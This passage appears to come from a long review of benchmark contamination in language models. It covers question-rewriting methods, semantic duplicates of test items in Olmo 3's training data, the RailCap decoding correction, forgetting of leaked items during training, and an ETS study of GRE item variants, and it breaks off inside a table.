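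Five more methods combine these edits. They include simplified versions of Clean-Eval and ITD that omit the original filtering and detection steps. MPA, the most extensive combination that stays in English, adds a scene, rewords the question and options, adds a wrong option and shuffles all the options.

The other four methods use the original only as a starting point for a new question. Given an ARC-Challenge question about how the Sun affects the oceans, the "mimicking" method produced one about the Moon and the tides. The other three produced questions that required recalling, applying or analyzing facts about the Sun's effect on ocean currents. Sun and colleagues tried these four methods only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

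The table gives fidelity and then resistance under mild exposure, averaged over the ten models.

| Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1 / 0.882 | 1 / 0.923 | 1 / 0.748 | 1 / 0.794 | 1 / 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 / 0.888 | 0.906 / 0.924 | 0.864 / 0.748 | 0.922 / 0.794 | 0.964 / 0.773 |
| Back-translation | 0.872 / 0.886 | 0.885 / 0.928 | 0.985 / 0.747 | 0.884 / 0.806 | 0.995 / 0.710 |
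| Clean-Eval | 0.881 / 0.886 | 0.893 / 0.927 | 0.831 / 0.758 | 0.889 / 0.797 | 0.964 / 0.810 |
| ITD | 0.836 / 0.899 | 0.846 / 0.937 | 0.811 / 0.768 | 0.791 / 0.829 | 0.963 / 0.801 |
| MPA | 0.686 / 0.901 | 0.719 / 0.921 | 0.790 / 0.762 | 0.716 / 0.834 | 0.957 / 0.871 |
| Chinese translation | 0.761 / 0.880 | 0.802 / 0.911 | 0.742 / 0.744 | 0.779 / 0.784 | 0.962 / 0.966 |
| Mimicking | 0.696 / 0.912 | 0.763 / 0.951 | – | – | – |
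| Recall | 0.655 / 0.971 | 0.766 / 0.979 | – | – | – |
| Application | 0.658 / 0.942 | 0.728 / 0.951 | – | – | – |
| Analysis | 0.666 / 0.970 | 0.763 / 0.976 | – | – | – |

Light edits such as replacing words with synonyms barely improved resistance except on RepliQA. On GSM8K, even the best method, ITD, raised resistance only from 0.748 to 0.768. MPA did better on some benchmarks, but it changed an unexposed model's result on almost a third of MMLU questions. The four methods that change the meaning had high resistance and low fidelity. Intensive exposure usually lowered resistance but barely changed the ranking of the methods.

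Sun and colleagues claimed in their preprint that no method significantly improves resistance on all the benchmarks. In the published abstract, they limit this claim to methods that preserve meaning and add that the other methods sacrifice fidelity for resistance.

Requiring a significant improvement on every benchmark is a strict standard. Each test compares only ten models, so a method could help on every benchmark and still miss significance on one. MPA and ITD produced significant improvements on some benchmarks. Whether those improvements are large enough to be useful depends on what the resistance scores measure.

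### Gains and losses after training

Resistance counts every changed result, including those where the model got worse. Let $g$ be the share of variants on which a model goes from wrong to right after training on the originals, and $l$ the share on which it goes from right to wrong. Then resistance is $1 - (g + l)$, while the exposure advantage on the variants is

$$e_V = g - l.$$

Resistance and the advantage give the same information only if there are no losses. Otherwise, resistance only sets an upper limit of $1 - \text{resistance}$ on the advantage.

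Sun and colleagues report both the resistance and the gain in accuracy for the original questions, which is enough to calculate the gains and losses on those questions. The table shows the averages under mild exposure, as percentages of all questions.

| Benchmark | Results that changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 7.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| MMLU | 11.8 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
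| TruthfulQA | 20.6 | 19.4 | 1.2 | 18.1 |
| GSM8K | 25.2 | 18.4 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| RepliQA | 29.1 | 27.8 | 1.3 | 26.5 |

On GSM8K, the models went from right to wrong on almost 7% of the questions after training on those same questions and their answers. Memorisation can't explain these losses. Fine-tuning changes a model in general ways, and a long calculation can go wrong at any step.

This makes the GSM8K scores very hard to interpret. With ITD, 23.2% of the results changed. If half of those changes were gains and half were losses, the rewriting removed the whole advantage. If the losses stayed at 6.8%, the advantage was still 9.6 points, compared with 11.5 on the originals. Both cases give a resistance of 0.768. The experiments that compared accuracy with an unexposed baseline are better evidence for GSM8K, and they suggest about half of the advantage survives.

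Training the same models on the 20,000 unrelated examples without the test items, as a control, would have shown how much resistance falls from fine-tuning alone. Sun and colleagues did check the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and describe it as largely unchanged, but in some cases it changed quite a lot. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose from 9.2 to 15.1 after intensive training on RepliQA, while Falcon3 10B's fell from 7.4 to 4.4 after mild training on MMLU.

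### Invented facts, reworded and translated

The RepliQA results are clearer because almost all the changes on the originals were gains. Synonym replacement had a resistance of 0.773, so the average advantage on those variants was at most 22.7 points. The upper limit was 19.0 points for Clean-Eval, 12.9 for MPA and 3.4 for Chinese translation. The actual gain on the originals was 26.5 points.

Assuming losses were as rare on the variants as on the originals, about three-quarters of the advantage carried over to the synonym versions, three-fifths to Clean-Eval's versions and two-fifths to MPA's. Almost none carried over to the Chinese versions. Heavier rewriting seems to remove more of the advantage, but a paraphrase in the same language leaves a good part of it.

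The Chinese result is less ideal than its fidelity of 0.962 and resistance of 0.966 suggest, because the unexposed models could hardly answer any RepliQA questions. Yi-1.5 34B gained 92.9 points from intensive exposure, so it can't have scored more than 7.1% before. Such low scores are expected, since the questions are about invented people and a model can't know facts about them unless it has read them.

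A model that fails nearly every question in both English and Chinese gets a fidelity close to 1 even if the translation preserves nothing. If it still fails the Chinese questions after learning the English answers, its resistance is also high. The result is decent evidence that these models had trouble retrieving memorised English facts in Chinese, but it doesn't show that a translated benchmark would still provide a useful measurement. On the other four benchmarks, Chinese translation had slightly lower resistance than no rewriting.

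Many of the back-translated GSM8K questions were probably almost identical to the originals, which may explain the method's poor result. Back-translation changed an unexposed model's result on only 1.5% of the items, while putting a meaningless web address in front of the question changed it on 11.5%. Nearly identical wording would also explain why RepliQA's resistance was 0.710 with back-translation and 0.709 without any rewriting. Back-translation that changes the wording more could do better.

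### Faulty rewrites and low fidelity

A low fidelity can mean that the rewriting changed a question's difficulty or the skill it tests, but it can also reflect how unstable the model is. The web address, for example, had a fidelity of only 0.885 on GSM8K, even though it didn't make the benchmark a different test.

Other rewrites were wrong. In TruthfulQA, the correct answer to a question about the voting age is that it depends on the country. MPA's version specified the United States but kept the original answer. An MMLU question about whether two actions were morally wrong became a question about the philosophical definition of moral wrong, and an expert judged the generated answer incorrect.

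Even some of the examples Sun and colleagues use to illustrate the methods are doubtful. For the question about the Sun and the oceans, MPA added the "wrong" option that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity. The Sun does affect salinity by evaporating water, which leaves the salt behind. Another method added the option that the Sun directly generates tides, which is at least partly true, since the Sun's gravity contributes to them.

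A model could lose points on items like these even if it knew just as much as before. Sun and colleagues recognise this problem and say that someone would have to manually check the output of any low-fidelity method. Manual checking removes much of the reason for rewriting questions automatically.

The methods that change the meaning may have high resistance partly because their questions are easy. Suppose an unexposed model scores 70% on the originals and 90% on an unrelated set of easier questions. If its successes on the two sets are independent, it gets both questions in a pair right 63% of the time and both wrong 3% of the time, which gives a fidelity of 0.66. Three of these methods scored about that on MMLU. Because the model already answers 90% of the variants correctly, exposure could correct few of its answers and so couldn't lower resistance much by helping it.

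Some of the generated questions look fairly easy. One asks how sunlight affects ocean currents and climate, and its wrong options include that geothermal heat drives most currents and that the Sun warms all latitudes equally. Others look harder than the original, such as one that replaces a simple reaction between an acid and a base with a comparison of several kinds of neutralisation. Fidelity and resistance don't show which kind is more common, but comparing the unexposed model's accuracy on the originals and on the variants would.

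Low fidelity is also not always a defect. If Sun and colleagues had paired each GSM8K question with an arbitrary GSM1k question, agreement would have been low even though the two sets are close in difficulty and test the same skill. Researchers need high fidelity to compare a model's answers question by question before and after rewriting. If they only want an overall score, they need a small difficulty shift and the same range of skills, which fidelity doesn't measure.

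### Lower scores on paraphrases without a known leak

Models often do worse on paraphrases even when nobody has deliberately exposed them to the originals. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, about 265,000 in all, and the answer options stayed the same. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking changed little.

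The stable ranking is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which of two models is better, but the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and paraphrasing would have to change scores a lot to reorder models that far apart. Six of the 34 models scored about what guessing would give, so paraphrasing could hardly lower their scores. Checking whether the ranking holds among models with similar scores would be a tougher test.

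Lunardi and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that models struggle with varied language. Leaked questions or faulty paraphrases could also produce lower scores. For example, GPT-4o mini's instructions were to complete any sentence fragment naturally, but HellaSwag's passages are often unfinished on purpose because the model has to choose the ending. The team checked the quality of the paraphrases, but a check of meaning may not catch every such case.

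The study found similar patterns for test questions and questions from the benchmarks' official training sets, which is weak evidence against leaked test items as the main cause of the drop. If exposure explained most of the drop, scores on the training questions should probably have fallen more. The evidence is weak because the comparison was qualitative and many models may have seen both sets.

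Navarro Carranza, in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, similarly found that two 7B models lost accuracy on paraphrased ARC questions, and considered both contamination and reliance on superficial wording as explanations. Neither study had an unexposed version of its models, so the cause of the drops is still unknown.

### Restoring scores without rewriting the questions

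It is hard to tell whether newer methods improve on these twenty. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, a survey of benchmarks that change over time, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no standard criteria for judging such benchmarks. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were still arguing that benchmarks should be built to resist contamination.

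Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, leave the questions as they are and change how the exposed model generates its answers. They also propose a better measure of success. A model that picks its words partly at random may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single right or wrong says little about it. If a model solves a question half the time, two attempts by the same unchanged model will disagree half the time. Hou and colleagues therefore sample many answers to each question and estimate the probability $p(q)$ that the model solves question $q$. Their basic measure is the average difference

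$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \big|\,p_{\text{exposed}}(q) - p_{\text{unexposed}}(q)\,\big|,$$

where the exposed model is answering with the correction in place. Suppose the correction leaves half the questions 20 points too high and pushes the other half 20 points too low. The overall scores match perfectly, but this measure gives 20 points.

Averaging over all questions can reward a correction for making the exposed model fail. In Hou and colleagues' samples, Llama 2 without exposure never solved nearly a quarter of GSM8K, so a correction that made the exposed model fail everything would look perfect on those questions. To prevent this, they group questions by how often the unexposed model solves them and weight each group equally. The same adjustment would have revealed the problem with RepliQA, where failing almost every question produces high scores for both fidelity and resistance.

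Their correction method, RailCap, relies on the observation that an exposed model tends to give nearly the same answer every time to a question it has memorised. It works as follows:

1. The model first answers the question by always choosing the most probable next token.
2. It then answers again with some randomness. Whenever its last few tokens match a run from the first answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next token in that answer to the level of the second most probable one.
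3. These small pushes add up until the model's answers are more varied.

Hou and colleagues report that, on several models and benchmarks, RailCap came closer to the unexposed model than earlier corrections did. They designed both the method and the measure, so an independent test would be useful. A strong model may give nearly the same answer every time because it can solve the problem, and RailCap could then push it away from a correct solution it hadn't memorised.

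RailCap avoids faulty rewrites altogether, but an evaluator needs access to the model's token probabilities and control over how it generates text to use it. An evaluator who can only send questions and read the answers still has to change the questions.

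## Semantic duplicates in a real training corpus: the Olmo 3 study

Sun and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, created the leak they studied. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks that had occurred naturally. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a family of language models, for semantic duplicates, which are texts that differ in wording from a test item but teach what a model needs to solve it. They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set drawn from Codeforces.

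The researchers also trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On one benchmark, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves. Like the questions in the half without duplicates, new questions written to replace leaked ones may therefore show inflated scores if they are of a kind the model has trained on.

### Searching 260 gigabytes of training text

Embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would have cost too much, so Spiesberger and colleagues used a random 1% of it, along with all of the post-training data. Post-training data consists of the example conversations, ranked pairs of answers and practice problems used to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Together, these made up about 260 gigabytes of text, roughly eleven times as much as Yang and colleagues had searched.

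The search had three steps:

1. A program ranks the training texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to that of each test item, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
2. For each test item, the program looks at the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets and picks 100 of them, either the closest or a random sample.
3. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judges whether each pair is a duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checks the pairs that the first judge flags.

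Yang and colleagues' decontaminator works similarly, but it often considered only the closest text. That would have been enough for MBPP, where the closest text was a duplicate for about 90% of tasks. On Codeforces, checking one text would have found duplicates for only 28.4% of problems, compared with 75.9% when checking the closest 100.

The team labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the judge. The judge accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs that state the same task. It missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which the training text poses a broader problem that includes the test item. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

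That conclusion seems too strong for the 76%. Each Codeforces problem had up to 500 chances to match (100 texts from each of five datasets), and a single false match is enough to count it as duplicated. If the two judges together wrongly accepted 0.3% of pairs, with errors independent across pairs, about 78% of problems would seem to have a duplicate even if none did. The 190 hand-labelled pairs are too few to rule out an error rate that low.

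Many of the matches are clearly real, though. Some published examples restate a contest problem almost sentence by sentence. The share of duplicates also rises from near zero at low similarity to 60–85% at similarities above 0.8, which random false alarms wouldn't produce. Duplicates of Codeforces problems are therefore common in this corpus, but the true share of problems affected could be above or below 76%.

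### Many of the duplicates are not paraphrases

One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere. Its match in the corpus is a C function for the same purpose, but C rounds 4/3 down to 1, so the function's answer is a quarter too small.

Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The two are the same problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. But the match is a standard exercise, and a student who had practised it and saw that it applied to binary strings would be showing real programming skill.

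The table shows how often each form of duplication occurred, as percentages of 1,150 Codeforces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs. A language model sorted the pairs.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Same task in another natural language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
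| Complementary problem (such as keeping what the other removes) | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

Paraphrases and translations, including the near-copies, make up only 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Most of the other pairs are different problems solved by the same algorithm. Many of these pairs would not count as contamination under the narrow definition in *IronLLM*, which excludes related questions that were written independently.

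A duplicate may also come with a wrong solution. In one Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Bob tries to minimize Alice's total. The matching training text restates the problem correctly, but its program has Bob maximize her total. The number of duplicates in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much they raised a model's score.

### What the standard filters catch

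Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the filters that several developers have described and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each filter removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
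| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The Olmo team had already filtered its training data, so these pairs are partly ones that string matching failed to remove. The figures are a fair estimate of what such filters leave behind, but they understate the share of duplicates that the filters would catch in unfiltered data.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that only one of nine published descriptions of how developers filter their data, the one for Google's Gemini 2.5, mentions comparing meanings, and it gives no details. Some developers have since described such a check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from benchmarks such as GSM8K and Terminal-Bench, using string matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. A check this thorough is practical with so few training tasks.

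For larger corpora, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest using a small open model to decide whether two texts are duplicates. Their first attempt, for Codeforces, flagged 107 of 128 duplicates and only 3 of 384 non-duplicates. But a quarter of the pairs in that test were duplicates. If the true rate were 4 in 10,000, the same classifier would flag about 78 false matches for every three real ones, so it would still need an embedding search to narrow down the candidates first.

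Even exact copies of test items can end up in training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since corrected this. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. Other explanations are possible, because the score had risen by over 10 points in the previous training stage, where they found no copies.

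### Training on duplicates of half a test

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7B chat version of Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items of both halves. To see whether any gain extended beyond the benchmark itself, they also tested the model on a control benchmark meant to measure the same skill.

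Spiesberger and colleagues used the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, one of three kinds of task in that benchmark of reasoning about long stories. Each mystery has two suspects. MuSR's makers generated every mystery from a logic tree that lists facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, so the team could create duplicates by keeping the tree and generating a new story, or by also replacing facts that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, the team reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and substituted categories, such as shapes for colours. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote alternative Python solutions with a comment above each line.

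In the table, the figure before a slash is the accuracy on the half used for training, and the figure after it is the accuracy on the other half. A single figure means the training included no duplicates of either half.

| Benchmark (control) | Training | Accuracy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Same logic, new story | 85.8 / 86.2 | 29.3 |
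| | Irrelevant facts changed too | 87.5 / 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 / 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded | 39.2 / 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Shuffled, substituted and reworded | 28.0 / 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 / 48.8 | 49.2 |
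| | Rewritten tasks and solutions | 55.1 / 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the half of the items it hadn't trained on as on the half it had, whether it trained on exact copies or semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, a gain that extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

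The model probably learned a routine for this kind of story, such as checking each suspect for means, motive and opportunity, because remembering particular mysteries can't explain a gain on mysteries it never saw. Such a routine works on every mystery the benchmark's generator can produce.

ZebraLogic shows no such pattern. Rewording the puzzles barely raised accuracy, and combining all three changes lowered it by almost 9 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that so many changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. About half of ZebraLogic was also already in Olmo 3's training data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model.

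Training on MBPP duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on one half of MBPP, 7.2 on the other half, and 11.7 on HumanEval. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Still, a gain at least as large on a different benchmark suggests that the model got better at programming, rather than that contamination raised its scores. This isn't surprising, because the training data consisted of varied, commented solutions that had passed MBPP's tests.

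### What the comparisons leave open

Similar texts that weren't duplicates gave no comparable gain on any of the three benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues take this to mean that being on the same topic is not enough. The comparison is weak for MuSR because the closest texts in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the team found no problems like MuSR's among them.

A more informative comparison would be to train on new mysteries that MuSR's generator produces from new logic trees, which would not duplicate any test item. If that also raised the score by 20 points, the duplicates would have helped only as practice with this kind of mystery. The equal gains on both halves suggest that this is what happened. Spiesberger and colleagues could have run this comparison, since they used the generator to produce 250 new mysteries as an extra test set.

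The training also taught the model how a much stronger model solves these problems. Claude Opus 4.5, which gets 91.6% of the mysteries right, wrote the step-by-step reasoning for the training examples. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, Olmo 3 reached about 82% rather than 86% or 87%. This may partly explain why the result differs from Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment, where Llama 2 seemed to get worse at one half of GSM8K after training on paraphrases of the other half.

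The controls provide little evidence about whether the underlying skill improved. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, a set of detective stories where guessing scores about 24%. Because the model could hardly solve these stories, a moderate improvement in its detective reasoning might not raise its score. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so there was no strong reason to expect its score to change after training on logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend choosing a control on which the model scores well above chance.

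### A more realistic dose

Because few developers would fine-tune a model only on duplicates of a test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are and mixed that share into ordinary training data. For MBPP, 40% of the texts they sampled from the 0.1% most similar to a task were duplicates. They therefore estimate that 0.04% of training examples, or 4 in 10,000, duplicate any given MBPP task, and they consider this conservative.

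The estimated rate could instead be much too high. MBPP's test set has 257 tasks, so four duplicates per task would mean that about 1,000 of every 10,000 training examples duplicate a test task, unless many examples match several tasks. That is hard to believe for general web text, but more plausible for post-training data with many programming exercises. An appendix also reports "tens to one hundred" duplicates per MBPP task across about 350 million texts. If that figure includes all duplicates, not only those the judges confirmed, the true rate is more than a thousand times lower than the estimate.

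The experiment used murder mysteries from MuSR, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. It therefore tests what would happen if duplicates of the mysteries were as common there as the estimate implies for short Python tasks. The team took the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, before any assistant training, and trained each separately on three sets of 10,000 examples. The clean set contained only ordinary post-training examples. The second set replaced 500 of these with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries, and the third replaced 500 with four exact copies of each mystery. The table shows accuracy after ten epochs, first on those 125 mysteries and then on the other 125.

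| Model | Before training | Clean | With duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.9 / 49.8 | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.4 / 51.2 | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.5 / 55.1 | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

On the unseen half, models trained with duplicates scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than their clean counterparts, and all three differences were statistically significant. The two Qwen results are more convincing than the Olmo 3 result, where the gap arose partly because the clean run got worse. After five epochs, the duplicates had not improved Olmo 3's score on the unseen mysteries (56.5%, compared with 57.4% for the clean run). The clean run then fell by 6.4 points, while the run with duplicates rose by 5.9 and finished only 5 points above the clean run's epoch-five score.

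A drop that large in the clean run suggests that scores can change by several points during training for reasons unrelated to duplicates. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so repeating each run a few times would have made the results more reliable.

Exposure to duplicates was also heavier than "4 in 10,000" suggests. Duplicates of the 125 mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, and over ten epochs the model trained on a version of each mystery 40 times. Before training, all three models scored between 50% and 56% on questions with two possible answers, little better than guessing. The experiment therefore mostly measures how quickly a model learns to solve this kind of mystery at all.

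### New questions in a familiar format

These results separate the gain into two parts. The gain on the unseen half is the part that reaches every item of the same kind, and the additional gain on the other half is the part specific to the items in training.

| Model | Duplicates: shared gain / extra gain | Exact copies: shared gain / extra gain |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.4 / 5.5 | 0.2 / 22.8 |
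| Qwen3 8B | 9.9 / 3.3 | 6.6 / 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 11.4 / 3.9 | 11.7 / 26.0 |

As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, models trained on semantic duplicates were tested on the original items. Most of the resulting gain also appeared on unseen items, while the gain from exact copies was mostly specific to the copied items. The item-specific gain from semantic duplicates was between a tenth and a quarter of that from exact copies.

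*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), another version of the same study, claims that training on paraphrased duplicates improves scores on unseen items more than training on exact copies does. The difference was clearest for Olmo 3, which gained 11.4 points from paraphrased duplicates and 0.2 from exact copies, but even that difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.084), as the current version of the paper states.

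Replacing leaked questions with new ones removes the item-specific gain. If the new questions have the same format, the shared gain remains, and comparing scores on the old and new questions won't reveal it because it raises both equally. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K could score as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, although both scores would overstate its mathematical ability in other settings. To detect this kind of inflation, Dekoninck and colleagues also compare performance with a different benchmark of the same skill.

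It is unclear how often the shared gain occurs. The gain was large on MuSR's murder mysteries, which all share one underlying structure, and uncertain on the other two benchmarks. The much smaller models in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* gained from copies of the MATH test by memorising them rather than generalising.

### Practice on the test task

Whether the shared gain counts as contamination depends partly on the definition. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a broader practice in which developers use what they know about a test's tasks to train a model. For a multiple-choice exam, developers might include other multiple-choice questions in the training data. The researchers distinguish this from leaking test data and don't consider it malpractice.

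Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that training on the test task makes comparisons between models misleading, because one developer's models can look better than another's only because they have had more practice on the test's tasks. On MMLU, newer models seem to reach higher accuracy than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers adjust for training on the test task, that difference disappears.

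The adjustment also affects claims about emergence, the apparent tendency of some abilities to arise suddenly once models reach a certain size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the adjustment largely removes these jumps, and that accuracy on MMLU starts to rise at much smaller model sizes. A small model may have the knowledge to answer many of the questions but score near chance because it hasn't learned how to handle them.

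In the MuSR experiment, the models began close to chance, and training on a few hundred mysteries may have taught them to apply reasoning they could already do. If so, the higher score would be a better measure of their ability than the clean models' scores, which would be too low. Distinguishing this from a shortcut that only works on MuSR would require a control benchmark that the models can partly solve.

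Some researchers would go further and say the distinction hardly matters, because developers can try to include every common task in the training data, and a model trained on all the tasks people need is useful even if it generalises poorly beyond them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this may be a reasonable aim, but reply that evaluators should then state openly that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems. Training on short Python functions helps someone who wants a model to write them, but training on mysteries is a source of error for someone using a mystery benchmark to estimate how well a model reasons in general.

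### Exposure that fades with further training

A text in the training data may also have no effect by the time training ends. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted test questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times. They kept 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison.

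They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their largest model, trained on that amount, scored 52.1% on questions it hadn't seen, 67.6% on those seen four times and 95.4% on those seen 144 times. So even four copies can raise scores substantially when the training run is short.

Longer training reduced the effect. With twelve copies spread through the data, a 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points when trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only early in training. After five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave no measurable advantage. Many recent models train on well over ten times the Chinchilla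 amount.

They then tested this on OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Starting from a partly trained version, they inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued ordinary pretraining for 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that slightly shrinks all of a model's parameters at every training step. What remains of an update made at step $t_1$ by step $t_2$ is the product

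$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, each step keeps 99.997% of earlier updates. After 100,000 steps, only about 5% of the original update is left. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models forgot test questions even faster than this product predicts. They estimate from it that OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

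These results suggest that a match in a pretraining corpus does not always inflate a score. They are less reassuring about the duplicates in Olmo 3's post-training data, because much less training follows that stage. Forgetting also depended on new text. When Bordt and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the same 100 million tokens, it stopped forgetting before the advantage was gone. Questions spaced evenly throughout training had a stronger effect than those concentrated at the end, and duplicates of common programming tasks are probably scattered throughout a corpus.

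Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies. In the models they trained from scratch, they measured the advantage of seen questions over unseen questions from the same benchmarks. Any gain from practice shared by both groups would cancel out, so those experiments show that memory of specific questions fades, but not whether a shared gain does. A routine that many training texts share may last longer than the memory of one question, because later texts that use it would reinforce it.

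The researchers also found near-duplicate questions, or questions that give away the answer to another, in every commonly used benchmark they examined, and they removed many of them before their experiments. A random split can separate the two questions in such a pair, so part of a gain on the "unseen" half can come from ordinary leakage between related questions.

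## Human test-takers who had seen a variant: the GRE experiment

Testing organisations had to decide whether variants could replace leaked questions long before language models were tested on benchmarks. Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an American admission test for graduate and business schools. *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items* (Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless, 2004) reports an ETS experiment in which 406 undergraduates took two maths tests in a row. The students tended to do better on a question if they had already seen one with the same mathematical structure, and worse if they had seen one that looked similar but needed a different method.

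### Why ETS wanted variants

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes a test that about 700 centres in over 160 countries offered, in most regions all year round. A leak does little harm after a single exam day, but continuous testing lets a candidate memorise a question and pass it on to someone who takes the test later. ETS therefore limits how often it uses each question, so it needs many of them. But Wang (2016) notes that on-demand tests such as the GRE reuse some items because new ones are expensive, so later candidates may know them in advance.

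ETS hoped to get more use out of each question with an "item model", a template from which a program generates variants. Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) give an example in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*. The candidate compares the distance between two cities on a map with a second length, and decides which is greater, whether they are equal, or whether there is too little information to tell. The table shows the original question and three variants, with the map distances worked out.

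| Scale | Real distance | Distance on the map | Second length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm = 30 km (original) | 2,000 km | 66.7 cm | 60 cm |
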